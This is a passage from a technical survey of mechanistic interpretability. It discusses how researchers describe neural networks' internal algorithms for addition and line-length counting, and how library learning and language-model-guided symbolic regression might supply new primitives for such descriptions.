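According to *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026), the solutions reported by Nanda, Zhong, Chughtai and their colleagues were well known before anyone looked for them in a network. Chughtai and colleagues say they knew of no earlier description of their algorithm, but its ingredients come from textbooks. Such ingredients may not be enough to describe every network's algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left these networks' algorithms for future study.

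## Computations with no short description in known terms

An extraction method sometimes returns a page-long formula, or nothing at all. The language may lack a primitive the computation needs, such as a remainder operation in a formula search when the network computes a sum modulo 3. The network may have learned many special cases, so every accurate description is long. Or the computation may be simple in terms of a concept that people don't have yet and so couldn't have included as a primitive. Any of these could explain why some transformers couldn't be decompiled into D-RASP.

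If a computation has no short description because the language lacks a primitive, a researcher can add that primitive. No primitive will shorten a table of unrelated facts, though, and if the computation uses an unfamiliar concept, someone has to discover the concept before anyone can name it.

Addition in language models is a good test case because several groups have described it in different terms. Models can add two small numbers without writing out any steps. SymTorch fitted its formulas for this task only to a model's answers, whereas the studies below examined models' internals.

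### Addition as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found the important components by activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures how the probabilities of the two answers change. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position, and about 200 neurons in each of these layers are enough.

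The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation against the two input numbers. Many plots showed a pattern that a person can name. For example, one neuron is active in subtractions when the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to whether the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and for 226 − 68 these increases add up to favour 158.

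The vocabulary is a list of rule types that the researchers drew up by looking at the plots. They assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most activate it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that the type predicts. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator, and the researchers could identify no pattern in the rest. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that type applies to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy on other prompts by less.

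Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. The experiments support the claim that these neurons matter on the prompts where they were predicted to matter. They are weaker evidence that no general rule organises the neurons. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 90 to 99 and another favours answers that end in 5, so that only 95 satisfies both. A thousand such neurons could be unrelated tricks, or they could all be instances of two templates that would make a short program: "the answer lies in this range" and "the answer leaves this remainder".

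The model's errors are also inconclusive. On average, more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. A noisy version of a general method could fail in the same way. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the rule types in terms that people find natural, which may not match the model's own.

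### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how a model represents a single number. They studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had used, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the activations for a number a as

C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry arranges the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair arranges them around a circle that repeats every T numbers, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

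To test the helix fit, the researchers gave GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the fitted activations for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 86% as much as substituting the real activations did. A fit using the nine directions in which the activations vary most reached 73%, and a polynomial fit reached 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. However, the nine-direction fit did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations probably contain some structure the helix leaves out.

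The proposed algorithm is the clock from the last section, applied to several circles at once. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the input of each of the 4,587 most important neurons with linear and cosine terms in a, b and a + b. The formula is short, but it has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, so the full description of these neurons requires about 124,000 numbers.

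The formula also omits the main step, which is computing a + b. It takes the sum as given, so it can describe how a neuron's output depends on the sum but not how the model gets it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this computation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed the same step in small networks.

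### Addition as lookup and estimation

Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained transcoders to stand in for the model's MLPs, then graphed how the transcoders' features influence one another on a particular prompt.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, going from "about 36 plus about 60" to "about 92". The other computes the last digit, going from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

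The network needs the lookup step because a single feature can't represent "the sum is 5". A feature is active if a total, with one contribution from each input number, exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same value as the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. The feature is then also active for a sum of 4 or 6.

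This limit applies to ordinary ReLU neurons but not to the gated MLPs in Llama models, whose neurons multiply two such totals. If one total is positive for sums above 4 and the other for sums below 6, their product is positive only for sums between 4 and 6. So what counts as a single step depends on the architecture.

The model also uses the lookup features outside arithmetic prompts. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a list of academic citations, where the model had to match volume 36 of a journal with the year 1995. The model may have memorised the table of one-digit sums, but it uses the table as a subroutine, which has a shorter description than a separate rule for every context. Some other features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, have no simple description in terms of the circles.

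### Several descriptions of the same neurons

These vocabularies overlap. Any rule that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it is exactly a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. The helix includes only three of these periods: 10, 5 and 2. They account for five ninths of the variation in the rule "ends in 6", so the helix's circles can only approximate that rule.

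Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 8 + 6 = 14 around layer 18, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does not rotate around a circle of twelve, as one might expect from the circular way models represent months. When the researchers transferred the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

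Much of this computation takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. They fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

One of these neurons multiplies two signals. In questions about the time of day, one signal responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of added hours leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In Nikankin and colleagues' vocabulary, this neuron would be a heuristic, or an entry in a lookup table for 0 + 1 modulo 5. In the trigonometric vocabulary, the neuron contributes an arrow on the circle of period 5, and the arrows from all the neurons in its group add up to an arrow that points at the correct remainder. On plain addition, both signals in every neuron depend on both numbers, so the lookup-table description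 fits less neatly.

The studies report different kinds of evidence about how much they explain:

| Study and model | What the test kept or replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama3-8B | kept the important heads and MLPs, with their real activations | 96% of the right answer's normalised score |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | replaced the top neurons' inputs with formulas and fixed other neurons at their averages | about 75% of the performance with real inputs |
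| Attribution graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | replaced MLP outputs with transcoder outputs | about 22% reconstruction error with the largest set of features, not specific to addition |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | kept only the 28 neurons in one MLP, with all other layers intact | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |

The highest figure, 96%, doesn't measure how accurate the rule types are, because that test used the real components regardless of their labels. The 75% is a better measure of a description, because formulas replaced the neurons in that test. Feucht and colleagues attribute most of their remaining loss to sums of two large numbers, where they may have missed neurons with long periods. They also don't explain how the model converts 14 into February.

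Periodic patterns alone would be weak evidence for the trigonometric account. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text. Both represented numbers with strong periodic components at 2, 5 and 10. A simple count of how often each number occurs in the text, made without any network, also had these components. A linear classifier could read a number's remainder modulo 10 from the transformer's representation fairly well, but did no better than chance on the LSTM's. They prove that a periodic component is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to work. The trigonometric account therefore depends on evidence from interventions, which is good but not perfect, since Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the periodic features tenfold to steer the model's answers with them.

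Errors on longer sums also point to a general procedure. *Close enough?* (Wen et al., 2026) found that models' mistakes in long additions tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary. There is no particular reason to expect unrelated heuristics to produce this pattern.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the mechanisms behind such abilities as an "interacting plurality". That seems right for addition, though the mechanisms are more orderly than a bag of heuristics. Much of the computation is addition modulo T, repeated for a few values of T and combined with an estimate of size. For that part, the list of heuristics was long mainly because its vocabulary had no term for the repeated operation. It is still unknown how much of the rest is a collection of special cases, and none of these studies provides a complete program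 that reproduces a model's answers, including its mistakes.

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example of a geometric primitive than the helix. The study examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line ends in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens without their lengths. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

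The researchers found ten features for the character count, each active over an overlapping range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. They then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a winding curve, a one-dimensional manifold, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

A winding curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using a moderate amount of space. On a straight line, 150 points must either crowd together or extend to very large values, and giving each count its own dimension would use too much space. A linear formula still predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that the model stores it as a single number on a line.

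An attention head compares the count with the line width by transforming their curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

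Interventions support the account. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count, the model changed its line-break predictions. They also disrupted the prediction by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code, and the insertion diverted their attention. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

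Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and say that using only the features imposes a "complexity tax". If the line width also had ten features, a feature-based description of the comparison could need 100 interactions, while the geometric description needs one transformation with an offset. The geometric description was also fruitful in the sense discussed earlier, since after finding one of these heads the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist.

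Geometry is the better primitive for this comparison, but it was less useful for finding the mechanism. The researchers' first attempts without features failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, and the features led them to the right ones. To draw the curve, they also needed a quantity that they could measure and vary. They had none for the steps that involve the meaning of the text, so they described those steps with features alone.

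Automatic methods may miss structure of this kind. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same approach to open models and found features that track position, but the automatic labels often didn't describe what those features do in counting. The data types discussed earlier don't fit well either. A symbolic search over the activations would start with six real variables that together encode one integer.

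### Concepts that people do not have yet

Sums and character counts are recognizable once someone has found them in a network. In work first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the line of play it selected from inferior lines it had evaluated.

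They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if training on example positions helped a weaker version of the network choose the stronger version's moves, and novel if it was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new positions.

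This is encouraging, but four players are too few to rule out ordinary practice as part of the explanation. The filter for teachability also removed concepts that were hard to pass on, so the result shows only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. And the players learned from examples, which can teach someone to recognise a good move without being able to state the rule, whereas mechanism extraction needs an explicit statement. One option is to coin new words for such concepts.

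Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (*From Neurons to Neutrons*, 2024) tried concept extraction in a field where much of the answer is known. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks arranged these numbers in a helix. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted binding energy by a constant amount, much like the "volume" term in a standard nuclear physics formula. Changing the helix's radius probably corresponds to the formula's term for an imbalance between protons and neutrons. Networks trained on data generated by the formula formed a similar spiral.

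The experiment suggests that a network's geometry can reflect scientific concepts, but the researchers could identify the terms because they already had the formula. A useful quantity with no counterpart in physics would have looked like another unexplained feature of the plot.

### Can people understand every algorithm that generalises?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that humans can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

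Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of generalisation gives some support to the conjecture. A network can succeed on new data only by using regularities, and a regularity allows a shorter description than a list of cases. The training data inherit regularities from the world, and a network that generalises has captured some of them. They accept that networks may also memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

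The weak point in the argument is the step from "short" to "understandable", because not every compression is an explanation. A description can be short in the operations that a network can easily implement and still be opaque to a person, just as the eml operator gives short formulas for functions that few people would call simple. A network may also generalise through a thousand rules that each cover some unseen cases, and a person may understand every rule without being able to predict their combined effect. Whether that counts as understanding the algorithm depends partly on how "understanding" is defined.

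The conjecture is also hard to refute. If researchers fail to understand a network, a defender can reply that it doesn't really generalise, or that the right concept is still missing. Researchers can test the first reply by measuring generalisation. The five formal languages on which transformers generalised perfectly but decompilation failed therefore challenge the conjecture more strongly than networks that failed on longer inputs. The second reply is harder to rule out, because there is no obvious point at which researchers should stop looking for the missing concept.

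Addition gives some reason for optimism, because a mechanism that looked like thousands of separate heuristics in 2024 turned out to contain a few families of neurons with a common operation. Line breaking is stronger evidence, although Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that models do consistently well because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Grandmasters saw only the chess concepts that had passed a test of teachability. These are all favourable cases, so they are a poor guide to how often networks use algorithms that people can understand. A better estimate would come from a random sample of behaviours on which networks demonstrably generalise, and would count every failure to find an explanation.

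## Learning new primitives from programs and from language models

People chose the primitives in all the operator libraries and program languages described so far. If an extraction fails because a primitive is missing, someone has to notice this and add it. Library learning automates part of this work by finding patterns that recur in many programs and adding them to the language. Language models can also suggest operations, formulas or whole programs that resemble what people have written before.

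### Compressing solved problems into a library

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) starts with a few general primitives and a list of tasks, each with a handful of examples. It then repeats a cycle of solving, compressing and training.

To solve a task, DreamCoder tries programs in order of probability, as estimated by a neural network from the task's examples, and keeps up to five that work. It then looks for the library L that maximises

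P(L) × ∏ₓ P(x | ρₓ) P(ρₓ | L),

where ρₓ is the program for task x, rewritten to use the new library. For tasks with fixed outputs, P(x | ρₓ) is 1 if the program gets them right and 0 otherwise. The other two probabilities fall as the library and the programs get longer. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into the length of the library plus the lengths of the programs, which is a two-part description length. Finally, DreamCoder retrains its neural network, half on tasks it has solved and half on "dreams", new problems that it makes by running random programs from the library.

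Programs can share a structure without sharing much text. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two recursive programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder stores about 10¹⁴ equivalent rewrites of these programs in a data structure with about a million nodes. It searches these rewrites and finds an operation the two programs share, map, which applies a function to every element of a list.

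New primitives can build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used the filter to find the largest element, and used that to find the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program has five function calls in the learned language and 32 in the original one. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10⁷² years, while DreamCoder found the short version in under ten minutes.

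As with PySR's operators, a larger library gives the search more choices at each step but fewer steps. If there are ten plausible functions for each of 32 calls, there are 10³² possible sequences, whereas 30 plausible functions for each of five calls give about 24 million. The neural network reduces the number of choices further.

DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. In another experiment, it started with list operations and arithmetic and had to find 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data. It first built vector operations such as the inner product, and after eight cycles it had found 93% of the formulas. Its library included a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both gravitation and electrostatic force.

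### What a new primitive costs

Suppose a fragment of six symbols appears in five programs. Writing it out each time takes 30 symbols. Defining it once takes six, and using a one-symbol name for it in each program takes five more, so the total falls to 11.

Most useful fragments also have gaps for arguments. With two gaps, the definition needs two placeholders, which brings the total to 13. This total excludes the arguments themselves, which the programs have to include either way. But arguments can also save symbols if the fragment uses one of them twice. XOR takes eight nodes when written with AND, OR and NOT, and three once it has a name. Two uses take 16 nodes written out and 14 with a definition, so defining XOR saves nodes once it appears twice.

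As in the ReLU example, a new name also makes every other symbol slightly longer. Adding a sixteenth symbol raises the length of each from 3.91 bits to 4. The fragment without gaps saved 19 symbols, or 76 bits. If the programs originally had more than 816 symbols in total, the extra 0.09 bits per symbol outweighs that saving, and the fragment should stay out of the library. A code that gives rarely used primitives longer names would reduce this added length but not eliminate it.

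*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduces Stitch, a faster compression tool. Stitch looks for the fragment that most reduces the combined size of the programs and the fragment's definition. Each symbol adds the same amount to this total regardless of the size of the library, so Stitch ignores the 0.09 bits in the example above.

Stitch builds fragments from the top down. It might start with "3 + something", find every place in the programs where this fits, and then try to fill in the "something". Filling a gap never adds matches, and no fragment can save more than the total size of the code it matches, so Stitch can abandon a partial fragment as soon as this limit falls below the best saving found so far. On DreamCoder's tasks, Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step and usually compressed the programs at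 least as well.

Bowers and colleagues also tested whether the fragments shortened programs they weren't learned from. They learned up to ten fragments from 80% of a collection of 250 drawing programs and applied them to the rest. For drawings of nuts and bolts, the programs used for learning became 12.0 times shorter and the held-out ones 11.6 times shorter. A similar test would be useful in mechanism extraction, because a primitive learned from some networks is more convincing if it also shortens the programs extracted from other networks.

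Stitch is fast partly because it compares programs as text. As a result, it does not match 2 × 8 with 7 × 2, though both double a number. *AbstractBeam* (2024) gives x + 1 and 1 + x as another example. Running Stitch on rewritten versions of the programs recovers many of the patterns it misses, and Bowers and colleagues report that this still takes less than 2% of DreamCoder's computing time.

### Why compression adds no expressive power

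A learned primitive abbreviates code in the starting language, so it doesn't let the language express anything new. A language with only AND and OR cannot express XOR, so compression will never find XOR in its programs. If the language also has NOT, compression can find XOR, but the language could already express it. In its most ambitious experiment, DreamCoder rebuilt much of modern list programming from a few operations from 1959, but Ellis and colleagues had included a primitive for general recursion, which in principle was enough to express all of it.

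The ranking changes, and the extracted answer can change too. If compression had made XOR a primitive in the earlier truth-table example, XOR would have tied with OR instead of ranking below it.

A size limit complicates this slightly, because new abbreviations let longer formulas fit within it. The running maximum takes ten symbols in one of the forms discussed earlier, too many for MIPS's six-symbol solver, but it would take only three with a primitive for the maximum. To learn that primitive by compression, however, the system would first have to find the ten-symbol version in some program. DreamCoder avoids this problem only when easier tasks lead up to the harder ones. The choice of tasks is therefore part of the bias. DreamCoder learned a library of polygons and spirals from drawing tasks, and one of arches and staircases from tower-building tasks.

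### Language models that use and name a library

*LILO* (Grand, Wong et al., 2023) added language models to this cycle. It first prompts a language model to solve each task from a natural-language description, then runs an ordinary symbolic search. Stitch compresses the solutions, and a language model names and briefly describes each new primitive.

In the string-editing tasks, for example, Stitch found the expression "a or e or i or o or u" in many solutions, and the language model named it `vowel_regex`. A symbolic search would have had to find the expression among 26⁵ (about 12 million) combinations of letters, while the language model could write it immediately. LILO then defined consonants as everything that is not a vowel.

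The next table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The language model was Codex, an early code model far weaker than current ones.

| System | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, guided by task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| language model with unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
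| language model with named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| language model and symbolic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO (named library and symbolic search) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Stitch gives its primitives labels such as `fn_42`, and these made the language model worse at solving tasks. Names helped in two of the three domains, but the model still did no better with the named library than with no library. The fairest test of the library compares the last two rows, where the only large difference is in drawing. Results in that domain varied so much between runs (with a standard deviation of 22 points for LILO) that three runs are weak evidence.

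The library helped symbolic search much more. When Grand and colleagues ran such a search without help from language, it solved 22% of the string tasks with the original primitives, 42% with DreamCoder's library and 64% with LILO's. On the drawing tasks, it solved 1%, 31% and 41%.

Some of the names were wrong. One drawing function was described as doubling a length that actually stayed constant. The program still runs correctly, but a reader who relies on the description will misunderstand it, which is a serious problem if the program is supposed to explain a network.

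Other researchers doubt that language models reuse libraries as intended. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems that build up tools for solving mathematical problems, did not directly reuse the tools they had learned. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, calls for giving the baseline as much computing power as the system with the library, since a gain may otherwise come from extra attempts at each problem.

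### Concepts and equation skeletons

A language model can also influence a search without adding any primitives. LaSR (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024, *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*) keeps PySR's operators and evolutionary search, but replaces about 1% of the random changes with changes that a language model suggests. The prompt contains the variable names and a few "concepts", English sentences about what good formulas have in common. After each round, the language model compares the best and worst formulas and writes a new concept. It also combines existing concepts into further ones.

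These concepts can be vague. While searching for the electric field of a dipole, LaSR produced the concept that functions such as sine improve the formulas and suggest periodic phenomena. LaSR found the right equation, whereas PySR returned one with many extra terms. But Grayeli and colleagues warn that a concept can help the search because of a quirk of the data or the model, and mislead a scientist who takes it seriously. A concept that favors sines might lead to worse formulas on data like the multiplication answers in the SymTorch experiment, where a sine term could pick out a few inputs.

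Of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, PySR found 59 and LaSR found 72. The 72 may be a cumulative total, because it matches the final result of an experiment in which four versions of LaSR took turns, each attempting only the equations that the previous ones had missed. LaSR outperformed PySR in either case, since its first version alone found 67 and giving PySR repeated attempts in the same way added none.

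*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a larger role. The model receives a description of a scientific problem and writes the skeleton of an equation as a Python function with unknown constants. A numerical optimiser then fits the constants to the data. The best functions go into later prompts as examples for the model to improve on.

LLM-SR scores a function only by its error, with no penalty for complexity. It encourages simplicity indirectly by favouring shorter functions when it selects examples for the prompt. The language model's biases also affect which functions it writes.

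After about 2,500 rounds, LLM-SR usually had lower errors than other programs after more than two million. The difference was largest outside the range of the training data. On a bacterial growth problem, LLM-SR's normalised error there was 0.004 or 0.026, depending on the language model, while PySR's was 1.01. On one of the two oscillator problems, LLM-SR was only slightly better than the best competitor, uDSR, with errors of 0.0002 or 0.0005 against 0.0007.

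### Discovery or memory

Famous equations are a poor test for these methods because a language model may have memorised them. Shojaee and colleagues found that LLM-SR reached low errors on the Feynman equations in fewer than 20 rounds, and that a language model predicted the text of those problems better than the text of newly designed ones. They took both results as signs of memorisation and made their main comparisons on new problems.

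A language model can't recite a complete answer to the new problems, but it can still recite parts of one. The bacterial equation, for instance, keeps the standard form, a product of separate factors for population, nutrients, temperature and acidity, and only the temperature and acidity factors are new. A scientist would use such background knowledge too, so this is a fair test of equation discovery. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would work on a network whose algorithm resembles nothing in the textbooks.

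Grayeli and colleagues tested LaSR on 41 made-up equations with odd structures and arbitrary variables. LaSR's formulas had an R² of 0.913 on test data, compared with 0.070 for PySR. The language model could not have memorised these equations, so at least some of LaSR's advantage comes from something other than memorisation, perhaps from summarising what worked earlier in the search.

Both methods depend on variable names or problem descriptions, which a network's activations do not provide. LaSR did substantially worse on the Feynman equations without the variable names, because names hint at an equation's form. For example, θ suggests an angle and therefore trigonometry. LLM-SR did considerably worse on an oscillator problem without a description of the problem. A hidden variable in a trained network has no name until someone interprets it, and a wrong interpretation could misdirect the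 search.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) was a larger attempt to prevent memorisation, using 128 synthetic problems and transformed versions of 111 familiar equations. The best method at the time solved 31%, with language models that are now well out of date. Newer models will probably score higher, but they have also had more opportunity to train on published benchmarks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes discovery and memorisation as hard to tell apart on the standard tests.

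### Programs that describe human and animal choices

Cognitive scientists face a problem much like mechanism extraction, because they want a readable program that accounts for a brain's behaviour. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used FunSearch to search for such programs. FunSearch keeps separate populations of programs. According to *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026), it picks a few programs from one population by score and length, ranks them in a prompt, and asks a language model to write a better one.

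The data came from a task in which people and two animal species learned from rewards which option to choose. For each species, the evolved programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models. The team selected the final programs mostly for accuracy, but the search also produced others that were less accurate and easier to read. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents a later system, DataDIVER, with a similar aim.

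These are strong results for behaviour, but better predictions of choices do not show that the brain follows the program's steps. Castro and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about cognition. With an artificial network, a researcher could also compare the program's variables with the network's activations and change those activations.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write code that describes attention heads in other language models. For each head, they recorded how much each token attends to the others in a set of simple stories. They put the strongest weights for several sentences into a prompt and asked for a Python function that predicts the whole pattern from the text. The language model then revised each function once, using some examples that the function fitted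 well and some that it fitted badly.

They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern. For every pair of tokens, they took the smaller and the larger of the real and predicted weights, then divided the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect match scores 1. The project produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

The program that the language model wrote for a head was rarely the one that fitted it best. In GPT-2, a program written for another head fitted better in 95.8% of cases, and using the best program for each head raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, another head's program fitted better in 99.9% of cases, and the average score rose from 0.28 to 0.67. This suggests that a modest collection of patterns describes many heads. However, picking the best of hundreds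 of programs can also raise the score by chance, unless the final test uses fresh data.

Many of the programs that fit well do little more than attend to the first token. Heads often do this when they have no useful computation to perform, so an accurate program for such a head doesn't explain much of the model's behaviour.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced attention patterns inside the models with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads the programs predicted best. They could replace 30 to 40% of the patterns without making the models significantly worse at question-answering tests. They conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of those heads. But when they deleted the same heads instead, GPT-2 did about as well until roughly half were gone, and TinyLlama until about a third were gone. The result therefore shows mainly that these two models don't need those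 heads for the tests.

Their perplexity measurements are better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with the programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did, at every level tested. Programs from the wrong category raised it far more than either, by over 1,000% once the first 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. The programs therefore contain some correct information about particular heads.

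Even a perfect program of this type would leave much of the mechanism unexplained. It predicts where a head attends, but the original weights still determine what information the head copies. It also works directly from the text, so for a head in a late layer it skips everything the earlier layers computed. Some programs call a ready-made grammar parser, which counts as one primitive although it contains a lot of computation. The score does not measure whether the network parses the sentence the same way.

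### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have applied library learning to network internals yet. Hayes and colleagues share programs between heads but do not compress them into new primitives, and Huang and colleagues fix their library for D-RASP in advance.

Both projects have produced programs that someone could try to compress. In D-RASP, a promising fragment would be the pair of operations that make an induction head. If compression found this pair in programs from many networks, it would be a primitive taken from the networks' algorithms rather than from a researcher's list. But Huang and colleagues' main experiments gave only 17 successful programs, and many of the programs' operations are learned matrices that differ between networks.

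There are more Python programs, but the prompt told the language model to end every function with the same two helper functions, one that makes each row sum to 1 and one that hides later tokens. Compression would probably find this shared ending first. Any fragment that recurs in these programs may reflect the networks, the prompt or the language model's coding habits. Stitch would also need to be adapted to Python, which Grand and colleagues consider feasible.

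### A prior made of human code

A language model also acts as a simplicity prior, in which a program of probability p has a length of −log₂ p bits. The model learns this prior from its training text, just as Bartlett and colleagues learned theirs from 161 physics equations. Code that people often write is short by this measure, and an unfamiliar algorithm is long even if it needs few operations.

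For a network that adds numbers modulo 59, a language model would naturally suggest `(a + b) % 59`. That expression gives the correct outputs but doesn't describe the cosines that researchers found inside such networks. A language model trained on papers about those networks might suggest the cosines, but it might also suggest them for a network that works differently.

There is direct evidence that a language model's coding habits influence the results. LLM-SR did slightly better when the language model wrote code in NumPy, a library for numerical work, than in PyTorch. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater skill with NumPy rather than to how each version fits its constants. In the attention-head experiment, the prompt also included a suggestion to look for patterns based on position or syntax, which may have discouraged other kinds of explanation.

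Strict tests partly address this worry about biased hypotheses. A program has to fit the data regardless of its source, and interventions can rule out a familiar but wrong mechanism. This is a good reason to use language models, but it only covers hypotheses that the model proposes. If the right algorithm is not among them, testing will at best reject them all.

Mixing sources helps with that problem. LaSR makes about 99% of its changes by ordinary evolution, and LILO's symbolic search was most useful for drawings such as snowflakes and staircases, whose structure is hard to infer from a verbal description. Python excludes far fewer algorithms than a short list of operators, so its restriction bias is weaker, though the preference for familiar code may be strong.

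The bias may be appropriate for some networks. A model trained on human text plausibly uses concepts such as vowels, quotation marks and sentence subjects, which people have already named and written code for. There is less reason to expect this of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Familiar code is also easier to read, which is a reason to describe mechanisms with it but not evidence that a network uses it.

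A fixed library has the advantage that anyone can read it and see what it leaves out. A language model's prior isn't written down as a list of primitives, and it can change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model.

### Inferring primitives from how learning proceeds

Researchers can ask which set of primitives best predicts what a learner finds easy, instead of assuming one. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) did this for people in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. They note that theories of a "language of thought", in which people combine simple mental symbols into complex ideas, usually take the symbols for granted. Different sets of logical primitives predict different learning curves for the same concepts, so data on how people learn can favour one set over another.

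In the earlier table of formulas, for example, "both" takes more nodes than "not both" if NAND is the only primitive, but fewer if the primitives are AND, OR and NOT. If people need fewer examples to learn "both", that is evidence against NAND being their only primitive.

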